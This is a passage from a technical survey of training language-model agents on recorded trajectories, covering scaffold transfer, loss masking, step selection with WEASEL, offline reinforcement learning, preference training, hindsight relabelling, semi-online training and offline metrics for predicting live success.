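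3. Automatic checks look for malformed tool calls, missing endings and too few explanations. By default, at least 80% of tool calls need one.

Song and colleagues needed 4,892 lines of code to bring in 13 datasets, and an average of 77 more for each of three scaffolds. They estimate that supporting 100 scaffolds would take about 12,600 lines, compared with 489,200 if every dataset needed a separate converter for each scaffold. Training on the converted data raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 0.4% to 20.2% in the SWE-agent scaffold, and from 2.8% to 20.4% in OpenHands. Mixed data generally produced better results than a single source, but the two were level at 32 billion parameters in SWE-agent, at 40.3% and 40.2%.

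These tests used the same scaffold for training and deployment. Thangarajah and colleagues instead took existing models and tested each in four scaffolds. SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 are agent-trained versions of Qwen3-32B, and Nebius is an agent-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The success rates on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Scaffold | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego | SERA | Nex-N1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | Nebius |
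|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% | 33.4% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% | 35.8% | 26.2% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 15.6% | 14.0% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the model's tool calls, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. The other declines are harder to interpret. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the spread in scores across scaffolds to training, since it is wider in percentage points for every trained model than for its base model. But Qwen3-32B, which had no agent training, also lost nearly three-quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. Apart from SWE-Lego in OpenCode, every trained model still did better than its base model in every scaffold, so training on logs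 from one scaffold did carry over to others, though less well.

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models learn a scaffold's planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model on 576 successful runs recorded in Claude Code, each with an explicit plan. Without a separate planning step at test time, the model's success rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code but by only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. These gains are consistent with the model learning some planning skill that transfers between scaffolds and a larger share of habits specific to Claude Code, although the experiment does not rule out that practice at software repair helped more generally.

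It is unclear whether training on several formats solves the problem. Nex-N1 learned from trajectories in many formats, but its score still fell to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a far more extensively trained model transferred well across scaffolds, and attributes this to the variety of environments, tool definitions and formats in its training data. Neither case isolates the effect of format variety. Recording the teacher directly in each target scaffold, as *Marathoner* did, at least avoids conversion errors.

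### The cloning loss, with the environment's text masked

After conversion, a trajectory is one long sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The behaviour-cloning loss covers only the agent's tokens, so the training code applies a mask, $m_j$, which is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. With $y_j$ for token *j*, the loss for one trajectory is

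$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Suppose a recorded agent buys a brass lamp in three steps. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the student starts with these invented values:

| Step | Recorded action | Student's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "brass desk lamp" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Open the second result | 0.80 | 0.22 |
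| 3 | Click "Buy" | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The total is 2.30, which is −log(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25), so the student would reproduce the entire purchase one time in ten if the shop returned the same pages. Training pushes hardest on "Buy", the recorded action with the lowest probability. If the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.43. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the recorded actions, so at step 3 it is the same whether the student's remaining probability was on reading the lamp's description or on leaving the shop.

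Suppose the shop's pages contain 300 tokens, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. Without the mask, these tokens would add 208 to the loss, and the agent's own choices would make up about 1% of the total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models after pretraining, warns that an error in the mask "quietly poisons everything". It recommends building the mask segment by segment along with the trajectory, then checking that the two have equal length, that the mask contains only zeros and ones, and that at least one token counts toward the loss.

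*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) opposes masking the environment's text and gives it an adjustable weight λ in the loss, where 0 is the standard masked loss and 1 weights environment and action tokens equally. To predict the next page, the model must anticipate what its action will do. The paper argues that training on actions alone can overwrite the model's knowledge of what actions do and make it assign little probability to useful alternatives to the teacher's action. The case against masking is stronger for imitation than for reinforcement learning, because an imitating model can learn about the environment from the recorded page, whereas a reward for page text would credit the agent with words it did not choose.

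A low training loss does not reliably show that a log will produce a better agent. In Lù and Reddy's experiments, student models trained on Gemini 3 Flash's runs had a lower training loss than those trained on Gemini 3 Pro's, but they completed fewer tasks.

### WEASEL: choosing steps for relevance and variety

The filters so far mostly keep or discard complete runs. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues developed a method, WEASEL, that chooses individual steps within each trajectory. It favours steps whose pages relate to the goal and which differ from one another. For a set of steps *J*, the score is

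$$F(J) = \sum_{j \in J} \Phi(j) + \lambda \sum_{\substack{i,j \in J \\ i<j}} D(i,j)$$

Here Φ(*j*) is the importance of step *j*, measured by the similarity between the goal and the page. *D*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between steps *i* and *j*. WEASEL compares the two steps' pages and the agent's answers (reasoning plus action), and uses whichever difference is larger. It measures similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. With λ = 1, importance and diversity have equal weight.

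Checking every possible set of steps would be slow for long trajectories, so WEASEL builds the set greedily. It starts with the best-scoring pair, then repeatedly adds the step that raises the score most, stopping at three steps by default. Suppose a trajectory has a search page (importance 0.80), two nearly identical results pages (0.85 and 0.84) and a product page (0.82). The two results pages differ by 0.05, the search and product pages by 0.40, and all other pairs by 0.30. The search and product pages form the best pair, scoring 2.02 (0.80 + 0.82 + 0.40), even though the results pages have higher importance. WEASEL then adds the first results page and leaves out the second. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues compared this greedy method with a check of every possible set of three steps in 1,877 trajectories, and it found the best set in more than 96% of them.

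In addition to the selection, pruning reduces each page to the element that the recorded agent used and up to 60 elements on either side. Models that already reason before answering, such as Qwen3-8B, also rewrite the reasoning in their own style but leave the recorded action unchanged.

The researchers trained three small models on AgentTrek and tested them on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task version of WebArena whose sites do not appear in the log:

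| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| All 52,000 steps | 17.7% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 random steps, pruned | 16.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 steps rated useful by a model, pruned | 19.4% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 steps chosen by WEASEL | 21.2% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

Training on selected trajectories raised Qwen3-8B's score 4.8 points above the untrained model's, a gain of eight tasks, and 3.5 points above the score from training on the full log. Selection also cut training time from 88.5 hours to 8.3, after about eight hours of preparation that other training runs can reuse.

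Qwen3-8B did best, at 21.2%, when WEASEL's selection was combined with rewritten reasoning. WEASEL's steps with the original reasoning gave 17.0%, half a point more than random steps, and random steps with rewritten reasoning gave 18.2%. The clearest evidence for selection comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained without rewritten reasoning. With the same pruning and number of steps, WEASEL's selection beat a random one by 5.4 points. Selecting by importance alone gave 10.9%, and selecting by diversity alone gave 7.9%, less than random selection. Within the diversity term, differences between answers mattered more (13.9% alone) than differences between pages (9.7%).

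The method also improved results elsewhere, though often only slightly. Qwen3-8B rose from 18.0% to 19.2% on the full WebArena and from 35.2% to 38.8% on WorkArena's simpler tasks. When NNetNav-Live, a log of real-world browsing, replaced AgentTrek, Qwen2.5-7B reached 12.1% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 10.9% using the full log. On a test of Android phone control, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 6.6%, compared with 5.8% using random selection, a difference of four correct answers out of 500. The method is also somewhat sensitive to its settings. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.5% with λ = 1, but 10.9% with λ = 0.5 and 10.3% with λ = 4. These comparisons also used WebArena-Lite, so λ = 1 may not be best for other tests.

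Pruning can hurt performance. When Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues pruned the full AgentTrek log without selecting from it, Qwen3-8B's score on WorkArena's simpler tasks fell from 33.3% to 15.5%. One possible reason is that pruning relies on knowing which element the recorded agent used. This isn't known in advance during live action, so a student trained on short extracts around that element has to search complete pages. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such drop with AgentTrek, but its score on the same tasks fell from 5.2% to 1.8% when they pruned the full NNetNav-Live log.

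### Situations that no run visited

Filtering and selection only change how much each recorded step counts. With a weight $w_j$ for each of the *N* steps in the log, the loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)$$

and a history that is not in the log has no term in the sum, whatever the weights. Selection therefore cannot supply a missing recovery or an unseen delivery form.

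More recordings from the same source bring diminishing returns. Lù and Reddy's student gained 5.0 points when the log grew from 285 trajectories to 715, but only 1.3 when it grew from 1,430 to 2,322. They expect further progress to need more varied sites or other methods of generating tasks. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that extra trajectories mainly improve an agent under one set of rules, so preparing it for other rules requires new environments. Still, form-filling and table-reading learned on six sites helped on ServiceNow, which was unfamiliar to the student, presumably because many of the steps were similar. On WorkArena's longer, multi-part tasks, the same student reached only 9.7%, up from 2.2%.

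Careless filtering can remove examples of recovering from mistakes. The success filter deletes runs in which the teacher made a mistake and never recovered, including any sensible attempts to recover. A step selector may then cut detours from the remaining runs. If it removes both a wrong click and the click that undid it, the student loses one of its few examples of recovery. Adding the student's own successful attempts restores some of the mistakes it actually makes, but only those it can already recover from.

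## Using rewards and failures recorded in the log

Many logs record the outcome of each run as well as the agent's actions. The outcome may be the reward in a shopping task, the result of a software test or a judge's verdict. Imitation uses outcomes only to choose which runs to copy. A learner that uses them directly could also combine the good parts of different runs and learn which actions to avoid.

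Stitching combines steps from different recorded runs into a sequence that no single run contains. For example, one run starts on the search page, opens the right sneakers and buys them in the wrong colour, for a reward of 0.75. Another starts from a saved link to the same product page, picks the right colour and earns 1. Joining the first run's search to the second run's purchase gives a complete path from the search page to a perfect purchase. Stitching is harder for language agents because their state is the whole history, and the two runs reach the product page with different histories. The model has to treat those histories as similar enough to apply what it learned from one run to the other.

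### Why value learning overrates untried actions

A value function, written $Q(h, a)$, estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action *a* after history *h* and acts well from then on. Q-learning, the classic way to train one, moves each estimate towards a target:

$$Q(h, a) \leftarrow r + \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step and *h′* is the history after it. In the second run of the stitching example, picking the right colour leads to a reward of 1. The maximum then carries that value back to the click that opened the product in the first run.

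The maximum also covers actions that no recorded run tried. Suppose a results page lists products A and B. The log includes purchases of both, but nobody ever clicked the "Trade in" link on A's page, so the estimate for it is a guess:

| Page | Action | In the log? | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | Buy | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product A | Click "Trade in" | No | 0 | 0.90 |
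| Product B | Buy | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Opening A now appears to be worth 0.90 and opening B 0.75. The agent opens A, clicks "Trade in" and earns nothing. The log had plenty of data on opening each product, but the agent overestimated the value of the next click. In live training, it would click the link, receive 0 and lower its estimate, but it can't get that correction from a fixed log.

The highest of several value estimates tends to be too high even when the individual estimates are unbiased. If ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate will average about 0.81. Each earlier step takes another maximum over estimates that may already be too high.

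Conservative Q-learning (CQL) responds by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha \left( \log \sum_a e^{Q(h,a)} - Q(h, a_{\text{log}}) \right)$$

The penalty lowers high estimates in general and raises the estimate for the recorded action, $a_{\text{log}}$. On A's page, with α = 1, the penalty is 0.91 when the link's estimate is 0.90, and 0.60 when that estimate drops to 0.30. The observed reward keeps the estimate for buying A near 0.50, so B becomes the better choice. An exact sum is practical for a shop page's short list of links, but an agent that writes free text has far too many possible actions.

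Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by learning only from recorded actions. It trains a second function, $V(h)$, for the value of a situation, with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_\kappa(x) = \left|\kappa - \mathbf{1}(x < 0)\right| x^2, \qquad x = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

With κ = 0.5, *V* is the average value of the recorded actions. With κ = 0.9, an action worth more than *V* counts nine times as much as one worth less. If three recorded actions in one situation are worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1, their average is 0.67, but *V* is 0.91. Raising κ moves *V* towards the value of the best recorded action, but never past it. IQL then uses $V(h')$ in place of the maximum in the Q-learning target, so the guess about "Trade in" has no effect.

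The policy can then learn from a weighted cloning loss that gives each recorded action the weight $\exp((Q(h,a) - V(h))/\lambda)$. With λ = 0.25, the best of the three actions gets about seven times the weight of either of the others.

In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) used a similar weighting to train a small controller around a frozen language model. The controller chooses among seven operations, such as retrieving information, checking a result and submitting an answer. Yi and Song gave more weight to runs that beat other attempts at the same task. The average score rose by 18.2 percentage points on 20 held-out customer-service tasks, although the same scoring procedure supplied the training rewards. They note that such a controller can amplify useful patterns in its log but cannot directly learn strategies that the log does not contain.

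### Cloning and value learning on new levels

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method cannot beat cloning, it may be overfitting its value estimates, or the log may not hold enough information to do better. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024), the main early comparison on new environments, found that the elaborate methods did worse than cloning. It tested them on WebShop and on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels automatically.

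The levels of a Procgen game differ in layout, appearance and dynamics but reward the same things. For each game, the log covered 200 levels. The researchers used another 50 to choose training settings, then ran the agents live on levels outside both groups. In WebShop, the shop stayed the same and the instructions changed. The researchers used 398 instructions for training, 54 for choosing settings and 500 for testing.

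Mediratta and colleagues compared cloning with CQL, IQL and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the agent to actions that the log supports in a given situation. They also tested two transformer models that predict the next action from the earlier steps of a game. The data for each game were a million steps recorded from an agent trained by live reinforcement learning. Of these offline methods, cloning scored highest on both the training levels and the new ones, but live reinforcement learning beat them all.

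A log of expert play contains few mistakes for value-based methods to learn from, so the researchers also mixed in play from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as well. Cloning still did best on the new levels. But when training and testing both used a single level, the setting the value-based methods were designed for, they matched or beat cloning on the mixed data in most games, as earlier studies had found.

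Mediratta and colleagues suspect that pessimism is the cause. Every situation on a new level is unfamiliar, so a method that avoids unrecorded actions may choose a poor one, while cloning can copy what the expert did in the most similar recorded situation. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because cloning also scored highest on the 200 training levels. The value-based methods also seem to have had trouble learning from many levels at once.

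The study also tested the variety of a log separately from its size. Increasing the number of levels from 200 to 100,000, with the log fixed at one million steps, substantially improved scores on new levels and hardly changed scores on the training levels. Increasing the log from one million steps to ten million, with the number of levels fixed at 200, improved both scores only slightly and left the gap between them about the same. The first comparison did not isolate variety, because the agent that made the recordings had also trained on the larger set of levels, and its play may have been easier to generalise from. Even so, both results suggest that recordings from a second shop would help a shopping agent more than further recordings from the first.

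In WebShop, a separate model wrote the search queries, and the agents learned only which links to click. Cloning had the highest average score on both the training instructions and new ones. On the training instructions, BCQ completed slightly more tasks perfectly than cloning did. Mediratta and colleagues think this is because BCQ clicked "Buy" only when its confidence was high, while cloning also bought partial matches, which earned partial rewards. On new instructions, cloning completed the most tasks perfectly. With longer training, scores on the training instructions kept rising while scores on the new ones fell.

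These models were small by today's standards. The Procgen agents had about a million parameters and no prior training, and the WebShop agents used BERT, which has 110 million parameters. The log of human purchases was also small because the researchers could recover rewards for only 452 of 1,571 demonstrations by replaying them in the shop.

### Later results with language models

The ranking can reverse with larger language models. In *Divide and Conquer*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Their system, GLIDER, uses one model as both planner and controller, with a different prompt for each role. To boil water, the planner might first set the goal of reaching the kitchen, and the controller then issues the individual moves. The controller gets a reward of 1 when the environment's reply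 confirms that it has reached the goal. The planner learns from the sum of the environment's rewards over the controller's steps.

Training starts with cloning and continues with offline reinforcement learning, using the lopsided error from IQL and the weighted cloning loss. (GLIDER applies the error to actions sampled from the current policy, so unlike IQL it does evaluate actions outside the log.) Llama-3-8B's average scores out of 100 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks were:

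| Training | Single policy | Planner and controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Cloning, then offline reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 68.3 |

Offline reinforcement learning beat cloning by about eight points without the hierarchy and seven with it. The hierarchy added the most, 14.4 points, when the model had both stages of training. It presumably helps with long tasks because the controller receives a reward after a few steps instead of at the end of the experiment.

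The mix of data mattered even more. The full system scored 68.3 when the offline stage used one expert run for every two of medium quality, compared with 29.7 for expert runs alone and 36.0 for medium runs alone. Hu and colleagues describe the expert data as somewhat homogeneous, and a value function has few contrasts to learn from when the actions and outcomes in a log vary little. The mixture also favours reinforcement learning over cloning, which copies good and mediocre actions alike. The unseen tasks still came from ScienceWorld, so these results are not evidence about new software or websites.

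### Pairs of better and worse runs

Preference training makes use of failures without a value function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two runs at the same task, a better one $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, and compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)} \right] \right)$$

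The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. The probability of a run here includes only the agent's own tokens. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the better run gains probability relative to the worse one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can also fall while both runs become less likely, provided the worse one falls further.

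*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to answer difficult questions by searching the web. After fine-tuning on 33,000 filtered trajectories, the model attempted each question several times, and a stronger model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per question, about 21,000 in all. DPO improved results on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 26.6%.

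Zhou and colleagues also found that 50 updates of live training with GRPO used about $350 of paid searches, and that each update took 20 to 30 minutes. WebExplorer-8B, which was trained by live reinforcement learning, scored higher than their offline-trained model on three benchmarks, including BrowseComp-ZH, where it scored 31.8%, and lower on the other three. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live training. Offline training still required live searches, because the model had to search the web to produce its attempts.

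### Finding the useful steps in a failed run

Like GRPO, DPO treats a run as a unit, so it discourages the useful steps of a failed run along with the mistakes. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*. Their expert, GPT-4, succeeded in only 4,106 of 11,338 recorded WebShop runs. Many of its failures contained useful moves that the student, Llama 3 8B, seldom made, such as going to the next page of results when nothing on the first page fitted.

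Their method restarts the shop from points along each expert run and lets the student finish the task:

1. The researchers pick five evenly spaced points in the run, and the student continues from each.
2. If the student succeeds from one of these points, the expert's actions up to there may be worth learning, especially for a task that the student cannot solve from the beginning.
3. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The later point becomes a situation in which the student needs to learn how to recover.
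4. If any successful continuation passes through that situation, the student trains on the actions after it and not on those that led to it.

In one recorded task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker expert, had to find a black living-room wall lamp for under $100. It opened a table lamp by mistake, noticed, and went back to search again. The student could complete this task from the beginning but failed when it started on the table lamp's page. The filters described earlier tend to delete recoveries like GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

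After three rounds of training, the success rates were:

| Training data | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All expert runs | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert runs | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| Preference pairs of student and expert runs | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| Successful expert runs and the student's own successes | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| The same, with useful parts of failed expert runs | 58.4% | 68.5% |

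The methods in the first two rows needed only one round. The last two methods used the same number of practice attempts per task, so the gains of 4.8 and 6.0 points do not come from extra practice. Adding runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the WebShop figure to 62.0%, but this took more practice attempts. Training on preference pairs did worse than copying only the expert's successes, which supports the objection to penalizing whole runs.

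Lan and colleagues' method needs an environment that can restart from any recorded state, so it is not purely offline. Such restarts are possible in a simulated shop but usually not in a real one.

### Giving a failed run a different goal

If an agent told to buy blue sneakers buys red ones, its run is still a correct demonstration of how to buy red ones. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied this idea, called hindsight relabelling, to failed web and tool-use runs. One language model lists what a run achieved and writes an instruction to match, and a second, independently trained model checks the instruction against the run. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98, and human raters accepted 97.1% of the new instructions for WebArena.

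Ding tested the method on 200 WebArena tasks that had supplied no training runs. Across four models, adding the relabelled failures improved success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 points over training on successes alone. Training on the same failures with their original instructions scored 12 to 13 points below the relabelled version, so the new instructions mattered more than the extra data. But relabelling cannot turn a failed attempt at a hard task into a demonstration of that task, and the student may learn mostly the easier goals that failed runs happen to reach.

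Lyu and colleagues added a score for each action in AgentBrew, their system for GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL. A language model first infers from the tool calls and replies what a run accomplished. The credit for action *t* is then the amount by which that action and its reply make the inferred instruction $\hat I$ easier to predict:

$$w_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I \mid \text{steps up to } t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I \mid \text{steps before } t)$$

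Suppose the log-probability of "buy the red sneakers in size 9" starts at −40. It rises to −25 after the agent opens the product, to −24 after it reads the same page again, and to −10 after the purchase. The three credits are 15, 1 and 14. AgentBrew sets any negative credits to zero and rescales the rest so that the largest is 2. This gives weights of 2, 0.13 and 1.87 in the cloning loss, so the repeated reading contributes very little to training.

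AgentBrew needs no rewards or check on success. It raised Qwen3-32B's average success rate across the three applications from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 12.3% when a model judged the runs and training used only the runs it approved. On Notion, the judge rejected nearly every run, and the model trained on the rest completed no tasks. AgentBrew reached 14.2% there with inferred instructions and 7.1% with the original ones. Success rates on Notion move in steps of about 3.6 points, so the difference between those two results is probably only two tasks. The partial-credit score is better evidence for training without a filter. It rose from 67.1 to 70.1 when the researchers added the worst quarter of the runs, which a filter would normally discard first.

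The credit measures how much a step reveals about the instruction, which is not quite the same as how useful the step was. A product page that names the sneakers makes the instruction easy to predict, so opening it receives credit even if the agent did so by accident.

### Replaying the log with the model's own history

Most of these methods train on histories from the log, while a live agent has to continue from its own earlier words and actions. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this difference. The student writes its own response at each recorded step, though the history before that response still comes from the log. The training signal comes from a teacher and from estimates of how much each step helped. The method improved results in a household simulator, WebShop and search questions, with less forgetting than fine-tuning. Each update was at least 4.7 times as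 fast as in the live version.

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, let the model build up its own history while the log supplies the screens. They call this semi-online reinforcement learning and used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots, to operate Android phones. A practice run proceeds as follows:

1. The model sees the first recorded screen and writes its reasoning and an action, both of which enter its history.
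2. If the action matches the expert's, the next recorded screen appears, and the model continues from its own history.
3. If the action does not match, the log has no screen to show for it. A patch puts the expert's action into the history in place of the model's, and the run continues along the recorded path.
4. In the final version, a second mismatch ends the run.

Each step earns 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.4 more for the right type of action and 0.5 more for an exact match with the expert. Each step also earns credit for the steps that follow, with the weight halving at each one. A matching action followed by two more matches is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. If the next action is correctly formatted but of the wrong type, the first is worth 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. The update compares several attempts at the same recorded task, both step by step and as complete runs, much as GRPO does.

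Lu and colleagues compared this with other training methods on the same data. Their offline reinforcement learning baseline applied GRPO to single steps, always with the expert's history. The results on live benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Training | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | AITW-Web | MiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 50.5 | 28.8 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.7 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 46.7 |
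| Offline reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 53.3 |
| Semi-online | 30.4 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then semi-online | 34.0 | 74.3 | 40.2 | 60.9 |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in real phone apps, the two AITW sets contain other phone tasks, and MiniWob++ consists of small web exercises. Offline reinforcement learning barely improved on the untrained model in AndroidWorld and did worse than it on two of the other benchmarks. The reward here was agreement with the expert at each step, with no estimate of later success, so this does not contradict Hu and colleagues' results. The untrained model's low score of 14.9% is partly due to the prompt. With a different prompt, the model scored 22.0%, slightly more than after fine-tuning. Measured against that score, the full method's gain is 12.0 points instead of 19.1.

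In one AndroidWorld task, the agent had to read a receipt in a photo app and copy the transactions into a text file in another app. The offline-trained model stopped after planning to switch apps. The fine-tuned model lost the details of the receipt and tried to create a file that already existed. The semi-online model kept the details through all 12 steps.

Patching improved results except when another model wrote reasoning to go with the expert's action. In a test with 1,000 recorded tasks, AndroidWorld success was 30.0% when the first mismatch ended the run. With patches that contained only the expert's action, it rose to 34.0% with one patch and 34.5% with unlimited patches. Adding another model's reasoning lowered success to 24.6% with one patch, while adding the student's own reasoning gave 31.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in style between the two models. The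 semi-online method also raised success from 5.0% to 13.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 28.3% to 38.9% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Semi-online training addresses only part of covariate shift. The model learns to work from its own reasoning, but every screen it sees still comes from the expert's trajectory. If the shopping agent clicks the rain boot, the patch replaces that click and the sneaker page appears, so the agent gets no practice at leaving the boot's page. The reward also penalizes any departure from the expert's actions, even one that would complete the task equally well.

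Lu and colleagues turned the same procedure into a test, Semi-Online Performance (SOP). The model works through held-out recorded tasks with its own earlier outputs as history, and each attempt ends at the first action that doesn't match the recording. If a recording has $t_i$ steps and the model matches the first $s_i$, its progress on that task is $s_i/t_i$. SOP reports the average progress and the share of tasks completed without a mismatch. The full model averaged 32.4% progress and completed 16.3% of the tasks.

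SOP tracked AndroidWorld results closely across models, with an R² of 0.934 (1 would mean a straight line predicts one score exactly from the other). The usual offline metric, which supplies the expert's history at every step, reached 0.470. Keeping the model's own history seems to matter, but 0.934 may be too optimistic. The main results give both scores for eleven systems, counting the untrained model once for each of its two prompts, and a straight line relating progress to AndroidWorld success across all eleven has an R² of only about 0.6. The published figure therefore probably comes from a smaller selection. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is the clearest exception. Its progress was almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter version's (17.8% against 17.4%), but it completed 31.5% of AndroidWorld tasks against 22.0%. A larger model may find more routes to the goal that differ from the expert's, which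 SOP counts as failures.

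## Predicting live success from logged data

Developers can save dozens of checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training. Testing every checkpoint live may be slow, expensive or unsafe, so developers usually compare them first on logged tasks held out of training. The scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they predict live success well in some comparisons and badly in others.

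### Step accuracy

The usual offline score is step accuracy, the share of logged steps at which the model's action matches the recorded one. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the recorded history and the current page, and proposes an action. The next step continues from the recording, even if the model proposed a different action.

Studies use different rules to decide whether a model's action matches the recorded one, so their scores are often not comparable. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), a step on a phone succeeds if the model chooses the right type of action and the right details. A click has to land inside the target element, typed text has to match the recorded text, and a scroll has to go in the recorded direction. A separate, looser score for clicks accepts any point within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded one. On a screen 1,080 pixels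 wide, that is a radius of 151 pixels, which could take in several small buttons.

Step accuracy has two main faults. It tests the model only in situations that the expert reached, so it doesn't show how a shopping agent would recover after opening the wrong product page. It also marks valid alternatives as wrong. If two pairs of sneakers meet every requirement and the expert bought the first, a model that picks the second scores zero for that step.

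Several newer tests accept more than one answer. *OpenCUA* (2025) lists multiple correct actions for a step in its offline benchmark. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings of a task into a graph of screens, and an agent passes if it reaches the final screen by any recorded route and declares that it has finished. An agent that takes a valid but unrecorded route still fails. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge individual steps, using 52,000 examples that people had labelled right or wrong. Such a model can approve an action that appears in no recording, but it makes mistakes. None of these methods shows what the agent would do in a situation outside the recordings.

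### A guarantee based on step accuracy

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, proved a bound that includes both faults. GUI-Libra is a family of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that operate phones and websites from screenshots. For a policy π with live success rate *J*(π), the theorem states that

$$J(\pi) \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Here *H* is the horizon, the largest number of steps in an attempt. *M* is step accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the recorded action. η is the average probability it gives to all other valid actions, so 1 − *M* − η is the chance of an invalid action in a logged situation. *C* measures the mismatch in visited states as the largest ratio of a state's frequency in the agent's live runs to its frequency in the log. For example, *C* is 3 if the page with the highest ratio is three times as common in live runs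 as in the log.

The theorem assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action. It also assumes that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the log, since *C* would otherwise be infinite. The proof has four steps:

1. Failure requires an invalid action, so the chance of failure is at most the chance of at least one invalid action.
2. That chance is at most the sum of the chances at each step.
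3. No situation is more than *C* times as common live as in the log, so the chance of an invalid action at any step is at most *C*(1 − *M* − η).
4. Adding this up over *H* steps gives the bound.

For a task with ten steps and a step accuracy of 0.90, the guarantee depends heavily on the other two quantities:

| Valid alternatives (η) | Mismatch (*C*) | Guaranteed live success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.80 |
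| 0.08 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is a lower bound on the success rate, so it means only that the theorem does not rule out complete failure. If each of the ten steps had an independent 10% chance of a fatal error, for example, the agent would succeed in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of attempts, and more often if it could undo some of its errors.

*C* and η cannot be determined from an ordinary log, and the assumption about unfamiliar situations rarely holds for a language agent. Once the history counts as part of the situation, any action that no run recorded leads to a new situation, even if the action was valid. The definition of *C* is also a problem because it compares each live step with all logged steps pooled together. In a log of ten-step runs, only a tenth of the situations are first steps, but every live attempt starts with one, so *C* would be at least 10 even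 for a perfect copy of the expert. The proof still works if *C* compares each live step only with logged steps at the same position in a run, and the table uses this definition.

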